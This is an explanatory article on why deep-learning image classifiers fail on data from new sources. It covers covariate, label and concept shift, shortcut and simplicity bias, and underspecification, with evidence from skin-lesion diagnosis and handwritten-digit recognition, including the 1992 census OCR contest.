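# Why deep-learning image classifiers fail on new data: evidence from skin lesions and handwriting

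## Image classifiers, their test data and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or a set of skin diseases. In 1998, one such program, LeNet-5, misread 82 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in its test. People can easily read several of the 82, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) attributes those errors to writing styles that were rare in the training images.

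Eighty-two errors in 10,000 is still a very good score, and a system built around LeNet-5 was already reading millions of cheques a month for American banks. But the test digits came from the same two groups of people as the training digits. When the writers, cameras or clinics change, classifiers with scores like this can do much worse. These changes are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the population of images that supplied the training examples and the population the classifier is later used on. Researchers have measured its effects for years in handwriting recognition and in the diagnosis of skin lesions (moles, spots and growths) from photographs.

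### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into one score per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. In the simplest version, which LeCun and colleagues used as a baseline for handwritten digits, the score for each digit is a weighted sum of all the pixel values plus a constant. With 784 pixels and ten digits, this classifier has 7,850 adjustable weights and constants. It got 12% of the test digits wrong.

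Training is the search for good values of those numbers. It needs labelled images, meaning images with a known right answer, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the scores for an image move away from the right answer. The aim is to make the average loss over all P training images as small as possible:

average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image P) / P

The usual training method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Because the loss is averaged over all the training images, errors on a handwriting style that accounts for one image in a thousand add little to it.

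Some classifiers compare raw pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training image, measures how far a new image is from each, pixel by pixel, and copies the label of the closest. A support vector machine keeps only the training images that determine the border between categories. It multiplies the new image pixel by pixel with each of these, adds up the products, and combines the results using learned weights. On the same digits, the error rates were 5.0% for nearest neighbour and 1.4% for a standard support vector machine. Both methods compare pixels at fixed positions, so many of the comparisons change if a digit shifts two pixels sideways or leans over, even though it is still the same digit. Straightening slanted digits beforehand cut the nearest-neighbour error to 2.4%.

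A convolutional neural network (CNN), such as LeNet-5, starts from small patches instead. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The network applies each filter at every position in the image and computes a weighted sum of the 25 pixels there. This produces a map of where one local pattern, such as an edge or the end of a stroke, occurs. If the digit moves, the map moves with it and otherwise stays the same. The next layer averages each 2 × 2 block of the map, which blurs the pattern's exact position. Later filters combine several maps into larger patterns. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a 7, which has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The approximate positions of these features are enough to identify the digit.

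Training sets the filters' weights along with all the others, so nobody designs the filters by hand. LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95%, which fell to 0.8% after LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 artificially distorted digits to the 60,000 originals. A modified support vector machine also reached 0.8%, so the advantage of filters was small on this test. A CNN's design gives it some tolerance to movement, but tolerance to an unfamiliar pen or a different colour balance has to come mostly from the training images.

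### The photographs and the image collections

Research on skin lesions uses two kinds of images. Clinical images are ordinary photographs from a camera or phone, and their distance, angle and lighting vary. Dermoscopic images are taken through a magnifying lens that suppresses reflections from the skin's surface, making deeper structures easier to see. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* that dermoscopic images have relatively even lighting and little noise, which makes them easier to process automatically.

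The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs an archive of more than 500,000 public images from clinics in several countries, and has held competitions for classifiers since 2016. The 2018 competition used HAM10000 as training data. This dataset contains 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions in seven diagnostic categories. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler collected the images over 20 years from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (*The HAM10000 dataset*, 2018).

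Many of the skin studies also record Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to sun, and using it to measure skin colour is open to criticism.

The best-known handwriting collection is MNIST, the source of the LeNet-5 results above. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits, written by a mix of US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later traced the digits to their individual writers. The USPS collection is smaller, with 9,298 digits that the postal service scanned automatically from mailed envelopes (Hull, 2025, *US Postal Service dataset*).

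### Why a random split tests only the same source

What matters, LeCun and colleagues write, is the error rate in the field, and the test set is there to estimate it. Developers usually take one pool of images and divide it at random into a training part and a test part. The test part then reveals whether the classifier has merely fitted the particular images in the training part. LeCun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for the gap between test error and training error:

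gap ≈ k(h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training images, h measures how flexible the classifier is, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More training images shrink the gap.

The rule holds for test images from the same population as the training images, which a random split guarantees. The pool's peculiarities, such as its camera, lighting, patients or writers, are equally common in both parts, so relying on them does not raise a classifier's test error. An internal test uses held-out images from the training source. An external test uses images from a source that supplied no training images. A developer who collects more images from the same clinic can bring the internal test error down towards the training error without learning how well the classifier works at other clinics.

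HAM10000 includes several pictures of some lesions, at different magnifications or angles, so splitting the dataset by image can mean testing a classifier on a different picture of a lesion it was trained on. Splitting by lesion or patient prevents this, but the training and test images still come from the same clinics and cameras.

The way images are collected can also make a dataset unrepresentative. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use skin lesions as an example. Doctors send a lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-proven labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Any test set split from that dataset will also lack the lesions that were not biopsied.

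### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift means that some part of the joint distribution of images x and their correct labels y differs between the training source and the place of use. The standard definitions distinguish types of shift by which part differs.

In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a clinic's new camera may give pictures of melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, a bluish cast, or people may write digits in felt-tip instead of ballpoint, but the correct labels remain the same. A perfect rule would therefore still work on the new images. This is hard to achieve in practice because, as Castro and colleagues add, the training images must cover the range of the new ones. There is no guarantee that a classifier will handle kinds of variation absent from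 training.

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Medical papers often call it prevalence shift or prior probability shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats all three names as interchangeable. A general clinic, for example, sees fewer cancers than a specialist one, and zeros are more frequent on mail addressed to New England, where ZIP codes begin with 0. In the part of HAM10000 from the Queensland practice, 342 of 2,259 images (about 15%) show melanoma, compared with 24 of 3,954 (0.6%) in a Vienna series from the routine monitoring of patients with many moles.

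Concept shift changes the correct label for the same image, and so changes p(y|x). Two hospitals may place the boundary between an atypical mole and an early melanoma differently. A vertical stroke with a long upstroke is a 1 in much of continental Europe but can pass for a 7 in the United States. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, call this the most severe form of shift because the rule the classifier has learned is now wrong. Examining the image more closely doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in it. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) gives the example of a ZIP code whose last digit is ambiguous on its own, but which a reader can identify by looking at another digit from the same writer.

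Real changes of setting rarely fit just one definition. The two HAM10000 sources differ in cameras, in sun damage to the surrounding skin and in the share of melanomas. Abdelsamea and colleagues also list a fourth type, conditional shift, in which the same disease looks different in another population or on another device. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a way to tell some of these types apart. The method estimates the class proportions in the new images, adjusts for them, and then checks whether the old and new images still differ. If they no longer differ, label shift explains the original difference; otherwise covariate shift is present, possibly alongside label shift. This kind of check would miss pure concept shift, which leaves the images unchanged and can be detected only with new labels.

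### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a classifier examines 100 lesions, 20 of them malignant, and flags every lesion whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 16 + 68 of 100, or 84%. Accuracy is misleading here because a program that called every lesion benign would score 80% without finding any cancer.

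Balanced accuracy doesn't reward guessing the common class. It is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each class, which here is 82.5%, compared with 50% for the program that calls everything benign. The correction matters greatly for HAM10000, where 6,705 of the 10,015 images show ordinary moles. Answering "mole" every time would give an accuracy of 67% but a balanced accuracy of one in seven, or about 14%. A network that Kinyanjui and colleagues trained on this collection had an accuracy of 86.9% and a balanced accuracy of 81.4%.

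Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The 100 lesions form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the malignant lesion has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high in a new clinic where all scores have shifted upwards and the old threshold flags nearly everyone.

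A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 30% of the lesions it gives a 30% chance of being cancerous are malignant.

Label shift changes some of these measures but not others. If the same classifier is used in a clinic where 5 lesions in 100 are malignant instead of 20, and each class looks as it did before, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. The classifier flags 4 of the 5 malignant lesions and about 14 of the 95 benign ones, so the share of flagged lesions that are malignant drops from 57% to 22%. Its stated probabilities are also too high. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer for any image are multiplied by the ratio of the new class odds to the old, (5/95) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.21. A correct probability of 50% in the first clinic becomes about 17% in the second. Someone who knows the new proportion of cancers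 can make this correction without retraining, but covariate and concept shift cannot be corrected so simply.

### The skin cancer classifier of 2017

Much of the later work on skin lesions responds to *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017). In that paper, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues started with a CNN pretrained to sort about 1.28 million general photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases. Only 3,374 of the images were dermoscopic. The network learned 757 narrow classes, and its probability for a broad class such as melanoma was the sum of its probabilities for the narrow classes within it.

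The comparison with doctors used biopsy-proven images in three tests: common skin cancers against benign growths (135 images), melanoma against benign moles (130 images), and melanoma against benign moles under dermoscopy (111 images). Between 21 and 25 dermatologists took each test and decided, for every image, whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The CNN's sensitivity and specificity were plotted as a curve, with one point for each decision threshold. Each dermatologist had a single sensitivity and specificity, and most fell below the curve. The CNN's AUROC was above 0.91 in all three tests. On a harder task with nine disease groups, the CNN's accuracy was 55.4%, and two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%.

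Esteva and colleagues argued that the large number of training images made the classifier robust to variation in zoom, angle and lighting. They cited a forecast of 6.3 billion smartphone subscriptions by 2021 and foresaw low-cost access to diagnosis almost everywhere. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature* was titled *The final frontier in cancer diagnosis* (2017). The excitement was understandable because earlier systems had mostly learned from fewer than a thousand images and needed hand-designed features, whereas this one worked directly from pixels and matched specialists at identifying deadly cancers.

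However, the test could not support the claim about robustness. Esteva and colleagues describe the repositories behind the test images as independent, but the same three (Stanford Hospital, a library in Edinburgh and the ISIC archive) are among the sources of the whole collection. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) accordingly classes the test as internal. The researchers had also removed blurred and distant pictures from the test images but kept them for training, so the test images were of better quality than ordinary phone photographs would be. They took care to keep pictures of the same lesion from appearing in both the training and test sets, and they said that the method still needed evaluation in a real clinical setting.

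A year later, Tschandl and colleagues introduced the HAM10000 dataset and wrote that recent advances had raised expectations of automated diagnosis without human expertise. They noted that such systems had so far performed only moderately in the clinic despite excellent experimental results, and attributed this to the narrow range of the training images.

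## Theory and constructed examples of why classifiers fail on new data

A low internal test error guarantees a low error elsewhere only if the two populations are alike in certain ways. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out which ways. Their theorem sets an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new source of images, given its error in the training source. It covers problems with two classes, such as melanoma and benign mole. Apart from a term for sampling error, it reads:

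error in new source ≤ error in training source + distance + λ

The distance between the two sources depends on the kind of classifier in use. Any two classifiers of that kind may disagree more often on images from one source than on images from the other. If they disagree on 5% of the old clinic's images and 30% of the new clinic's, the gap is 25 percentage points. The distance is the largest such gap over all possible pairs.

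The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single rule can achieve. Concept shift makes λ large because no single rule can then be accurate on both sources. Suppose the stroke that is a 1 in one country and a 7 in another makes up 3% of the digits in each. Any rule that classifies digits one at a time gets the stroke wrong in at least one of the countries, so λ is at least 3%.

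The proof has three steps. First, a classifier can be wrong in the new source only where the best joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. Second, their rate of disagreement in the new source is at most their rate in the training source plus the distance between the sources. Third, they can disagree in the training source only where at least one of them is wrong. The classifier's error in the new source is therefore at most its error in the training source, plus the distance, plus λ, the sum of the joint rule's error rates in the two sources.

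Estimating the distance requires no labels from the new clinic. Ben-David and colleagues mix unlabelled examples from both sources and train a second classifier to tell which source each came from. If this classifier does no better than guessing, the estimated distance is 0. If it misclassifies 10% of the examples from each source, the estimate is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80.

An estimated distance of 0.80 makes the limit on error nearly useless, since guessing between two classes gives an error of only 0.50. Images from two clinics can be easy to tell apart for reasons that don't affect diagnosis, such as a black border that one camera adds. The estimate can also fall below the true distance, in which case the limit isn't guaranteed to hold. λ is even harder to estimate because it requires labelled images from the new source, and anyone with enough of those could train on them directly.

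Ben-David and colleagues applied the theory to Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of one type of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. With 1,600 word features and about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, the formula's sampling term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left that term out, but the distance alone was still well above 0.5 for books and DVDs. However, classifiers trained on more distant product types did have higher error rates on clothing reviews. The theorem gives the conditions for a classifier to transfer safely, and its distance can help to rank sources, but it can rarely be used to predict an error rate.

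### Coloured MNIST

The theorem also does not explain why a network would learn a rule that fails elsewhere when a better one exists. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an example in which every relevant probability is known. They labelled MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then switched each label with a probability of 25% and coloured each digit red or green. In the training set, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. In the test set, this pairing is usually reversed.

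| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A rule based on shape alone has an expected training error of 25%, compared with an average of 15% for a rule based on colour alone. Combining the two cues doesn't reduce the error further, because in the 32.5% of training images where they indicate different labels, colour is right more often (0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% of all images) than shape (0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%). The best rule for the training data therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and shape affects only the confidence of the prediction. On the test set, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

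A small network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. When they trained on greyscale versions instead, the figures were 73.5% and 73.0%, so the network was quite capable of learning shape. It learned colour because colour gave a lower training error. (Its 87.4% is slightly more than shape and colour together can be expected to give, so it had probably memorised some individual images too.)

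The bound is loose in this example. For rules that use only shape and colour, the distance is 0.375, the difference between the 70% of test images and the 32.5% of training images on which the two cues disagree. The best joint rule follows shape and has an error of 25% on both training and test images, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 0.50. The limit on test error is therefore 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.50 = 1.025 for the colour rule and 1.125 for the shape rule. Both limits exceed 1, so neither rules out any error rate. The shape rule also has the higher limit, although its actual test error is 25% and the colour rule's is 90%.

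By the standard definitions, a change of colour is concept shift rather than covariate shift, because a red digit between 5 and 9 has the label 1 with a probability of 94% in training and 25% in the test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) presents a variant with true covariate shift. Its labels contain no errors, and colour is linked to the label because some combinations of digit and colour are kept more often than others. Shape always predicts the label correctly, so a network can reach zero training error without using colour.

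The source of the labels partly determines which version is closer to medicine. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the relation between image and label tends to be stable when people label images by looking at them, as with handwritten digits. It may be less stable when the label comes from something outside the image, such as a biopsy.

Colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two training sets, which suggests that the relation is unreliable. Ordinary training pools the sets and discards this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that MNIST itself lost similar information when its creators shuffled the writers to give the training and test sets similar mixes. They propose invariant risk minimisation, a training method intended to use such differences.

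### Shortcuts that internal tests cannot detect

Colour in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It had a lower training error than shape, but a cue can be a shortcut without having a lower error. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

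All three rules also classify the internal test images correctly, because those images have the same arrangement. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects. A CNN would have avoided this particular shortcut, because its filters respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

Geirhos and colleagues give a medical example, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier could predict it fairly well from the hospital alone. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many such shortcuts.

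### The preference for simple cues

When several rules fit the training data, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a cue by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler cue. A cue that is high in all positive cases and low in all negative ones needs one piece, while a cue along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

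Shah and colleagues created data with one single-cut cue and many banded cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they scrambled the values of some cues across examples and tested the network again. Scrambling all the banded cues did not change its accuracy, but scrambling the single-cut cue reduced it to guessing, even when there were 249 banded cues. They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, one single-cut cue and one three-band cue. After a few steps of training, the weights on the single-cut cue are larger than those on the banded cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

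A likely reason is that a weighted sum can use a single-cut cue from the start of training. Once that cue has lowered the loss, the remaining loss does little to move the other weights from their starting values.

Shah and colleagues joined handwritten 0s to photographs of cars and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks, then trained four standard CNNs to tell the two kinds of pair apart. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their scores, although a CNN trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time. The digit was both simpler and more predictive than the photograph, so this result doesn't show which property mattered. In another experiment, the simple cue was only 95% accurate, while the more complex banded cues were 100% accurate. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95%, but they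 learned the banded cues and scored 100% when trained on data without the simple cue.

These are artificial cues with no overlap between them, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that networks behave this way more widely. Later work suggests that the preference is real but less fixed than their experiments imply. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description, in bits, is

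total = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of training images, and the extra bits reflect how poorly the rule predicts. Suppose a simple rule takes 200 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a complex one takes 2,200 bits and costs 0.1. The complex rule gives the shorter total once N exceeds 2,000 ÷ 0.2 = 10,000 images. With fewer images, the simple rule does.

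Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Coloured MNIST with a third cue, a small watermark whose pattern depends on the source of the image, so using it means memorising many patterns. As the amount of training data increased, the networks changed which cues they relied on, in the order the theory predicts. Extra data can therefore help by making shape worth learning instead of colour, but beyond some point it can also do harm by making the watermarks worth learning. In a clinic, the equivalent of a watermark might be a subtle trace of the camera or of image processing.

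Other recent results count against treating simplicity bias as a defect. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. They made the models respond more to coarse patterns and less to fine detail, their measure of a stronger bias. The adjusted models tended to do better under distribution shift, but models with a weaker bias better withstood images deliberately altered to fool them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the bias is very effective on average and attributes much of it to design choices, especially the function that each unit applies to its input.

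Simplicity bias is not always harmful, because the simplest cue may be the right one. It does harm when that cue is a shortcut, and perhaps also when one group's images are harder to learn than another's. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can widen accuracy gaps between groups even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

### Texture, local shape and colour

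The best-known claim about which cues networks prefer in photographs is that they favor texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs that developers commonly use for pretraining, including for skin classifiers. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

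The training images help explain this. A CNN restricted to patches 9 pixels wide still had the correct ImageNet category among its top five answers 70% of the time, so small patches contain enough information for much of the task. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture uninformative, ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose to 81%, which shows that the same network design can learn to use either texture or shape.

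*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. It points out that the texture in the mixed pictures often covers the background as well as the object, and can include parts of the shape it came from. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

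| | Texture smoothed | Large-scale shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP model | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Breaking up local shape, by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, lowered performance by far the most. Newer training methods made this drop considerably smaller, and the CLIP model came close to human performance. None of the alterations isolates a single feature perfectly, since smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds edges that no real photograph has. The two studies also measure different things, because a network may classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still perform well when texture is removed. Both studies are consistent with the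 view that older CNNs relied heavily on small parts of the image and too little on how the parts fit together.

The texture claim cannot be assumed to hold for skin lesions. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical collections, and smoothing away texture had relatively little effect for DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy in most of the collections. Colour is a legitimate diagnostic sign, but it also varies with the camera, the lighting and the patient's skin, so a classifier that relies on it could be sensitive to all three.

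### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training the same network twice can produce classifiers with different faults. Training data that favour a shortcut, or a training procedure that reliably leads to the simplest cue, should produce the same fault each time, so neither explains these differences. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on an internal test. The classifier a developer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

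Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The average fell by 56 points, far more than accuracy varied between runs. Underspecification accounts for the variation between runs, but most of the drop was common to all 50 networks.

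The dermatology test used ten networks that classified skin conditions from clinical photographs. All were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same images, differing only in the random starting weights of the layers added for fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues grouped the test images by Fitzpatrick skin type and measured how much accuracy varied across the ten networks within each group. Accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, so the researchers also shuffled the skin types among the images many times and repeated the measurement. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as much variation from shuffled groups.

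| Fitzpatrick skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Four independent comparisons would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower even if the seed made no systematic difference. With 109 images of type V, the test had little chance of detecting a difference in the darker skin types. The images also came from the ordinary test set, so the result concerns differences between patient groups within one source, not a move to a new clinic.

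The evidence from eye images is stronger and involves a real shift. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the seed, varied more in AUROC on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on 3,712 standard test images (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost equally good calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A developer would have had no reason to prefer either network based on internal tests.

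### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Not every failure at a new clinic involves a shortcut or an unlucky seed. Under label shift the probabilities alone can be wrong, and the correction shown earlier for the odds of cancer is one case of a formula for any number of classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given image x in the training source is

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so marking the new quantities with a prime gives

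p'(y|x) = p(x|y) · p'(y) / p'(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes p(x|y). What remains is the old probability multiplied by p'(y)/p(y) and by p(x)/p'(x). The last factor is the same for every class, so it affects only the scaling:

p'(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p'(y)/p(y)

The formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

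Suppose half the training images showed melanoma, but 2% of lesions at the new clinic are melanomas. If the classifier gives a lesion a melanoma score of 0.90, correcting for the lower rate changes the melanoma score to 0.90 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.036 and the benign score to 0.10 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.196. Rescaling the two scores to sum to 1 gives a melanoma probability of 0.036/(0.036 + 0.196), or about 0.16. The original score would have to be 0.98 for the corrected probability to be 0.50. The correction assumes that the original scores were well calibrated.

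The clinic's proportion of melanomas may be unknown. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate it without labels from the new source. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. If a share q of the lesions are melanomas, it should flag 0.80q + 0.15(1 − q) of all lesions. If it flags 18.25% at the new clinic, solving for q gives 5%. With more classes, the same calculation uses a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with an older one, which finds the class proportions that best account for the classifier's probabilities on the new images.

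Both depend on each class looking the same as before. Suppose the new clinic's camera also raises the false-alarm rate from 15% to 20%. The classifier then flags 23% of lesions, and the equation gives a malignant share of 12.3%, although the true share is still 5%. Correcting the scores with that figure would make them too high.

### Identifying the cause at a real clinic

Researchers who construct a dataset know which cue is misleading because they put it there, and they can change it while keeping everything else fixed. At a new clinic, the camera, the patients, the mix of diseases and the doctors' criteria may all differ at once, so a poor result can have several explanations. In the earlier example of label shift, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant fell from 57% to 22% because cancers became rarer. A new camera would produce the same fall if it cut the classifier's specificity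 from 85% to 29% while the proportion of cancers stayed at 20%.

Labelled images from the clinic would distinguish these two cases, since pure label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but they would not show why specificity had fallen. Retraining with other seeds would show how much of the fall varies from run to run, but a fall common to every run could still come from a shortcut, from benign lesions that are harder to recognise, or from a different diagnostic standard. Coloured MNIST and the star-and-moon pictures show that a shortcut can make accuracy collapse, but not how often shortcuts do so in dermatology or how much they reduce accuracy there.

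## Digit recognisers tested on other people's handwriting

Researchers can change the source of handwriting images just by giving the same form to different people. This happened in a 1992 contest for character-reading programs, run by the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers wanted to know how well machines could read census forms, but the training characters came from the bureau's field staff and the test characters came from high-school students.

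### The census contest of 1992

*The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of character recognisers for which 26 groups returned results, among them AT&T Bell Laboratories, IBM and Kodak. NIST had sent the groups more than 300,000 digits and letters that 2,100 field workers had written in the boxes of a form. The test characters came from 500 students who filled in a similar form during class. The groups did not have to train on the field workers' characters, and some used their own collections.

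About half of the programs misread fewer than 5% of the test digits. The best misread 1.56%, while a person who sorted 10,000 of these digits at about two per second misread 1.57%. Most participants still found the students' characters different from the training characters and harder to recognise. Programs trained only on the staff's writing generally did worse than those also trained on other writing.

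Kodak entered two versions of the same program. The first learned from the staff's digits and misread 4.7% of the students' digits. For the second, Kodak added sevens with a bar through the stem, a European form that was far more common among the students than among the staff. The error rate fell to 4.1%, which on 58,646 test digits is nearly 400 fewer mistakes, or about 14% of the first version's errors. This part of the problem was covariate shift, because the crossed form was more common among the students but meant seven in both groups.

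After the contest, the German company AEG retrained its program on its own collection of digits instead of the staff's, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. This is weaker evidence about writing style, because AEG's collection may also have been larger or better in other ways.

### Field staff and students compared

The contest could not show how many of the errors came from unfamiliar handwriting and how many from handwriting that was harder to read. Separating the two requires a classifier trained on students' handwriting as well. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, tested the same classifier with all four combinations of training group and test group.

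Grother took 500 writers from each collection and divided them into ten blocks of 50. In the tests within a collection, the classifier was trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, with each block taking a turn as the test set. In the tests across collections, it was trained on 450 writers from one collection and tested on all ten blocks of the other. The test digits therefore always came from people whose writing was not in the training data.

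The classifier first finds the 48 patterns of pixels that account for most of the variation among the training images. It then describes each image by 48 numbers, which measure how much of each pattern the image contains. To read a new digit, it measures the distance d between the new image's numbers and those of every training image, and computes a score for each possible answer:

score for digit k = sum of exp(−d²/2σ²) over all training images of k

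The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Close matches count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing, so the method is a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The error rates for digits were as follows.

| | Tested on staff | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on staff | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained on staff misread 6.8% of students' digits, four times the 1.7% it misread from other staff. Part of the increase arose because the students' digits were harder to classify, since even a classifier trained on students misread 3.8% of other students' digits. This difficulty accounts for about 2.1 points of the 5.1-point increase, and training on staff instead of students accounts for the other 3.0.

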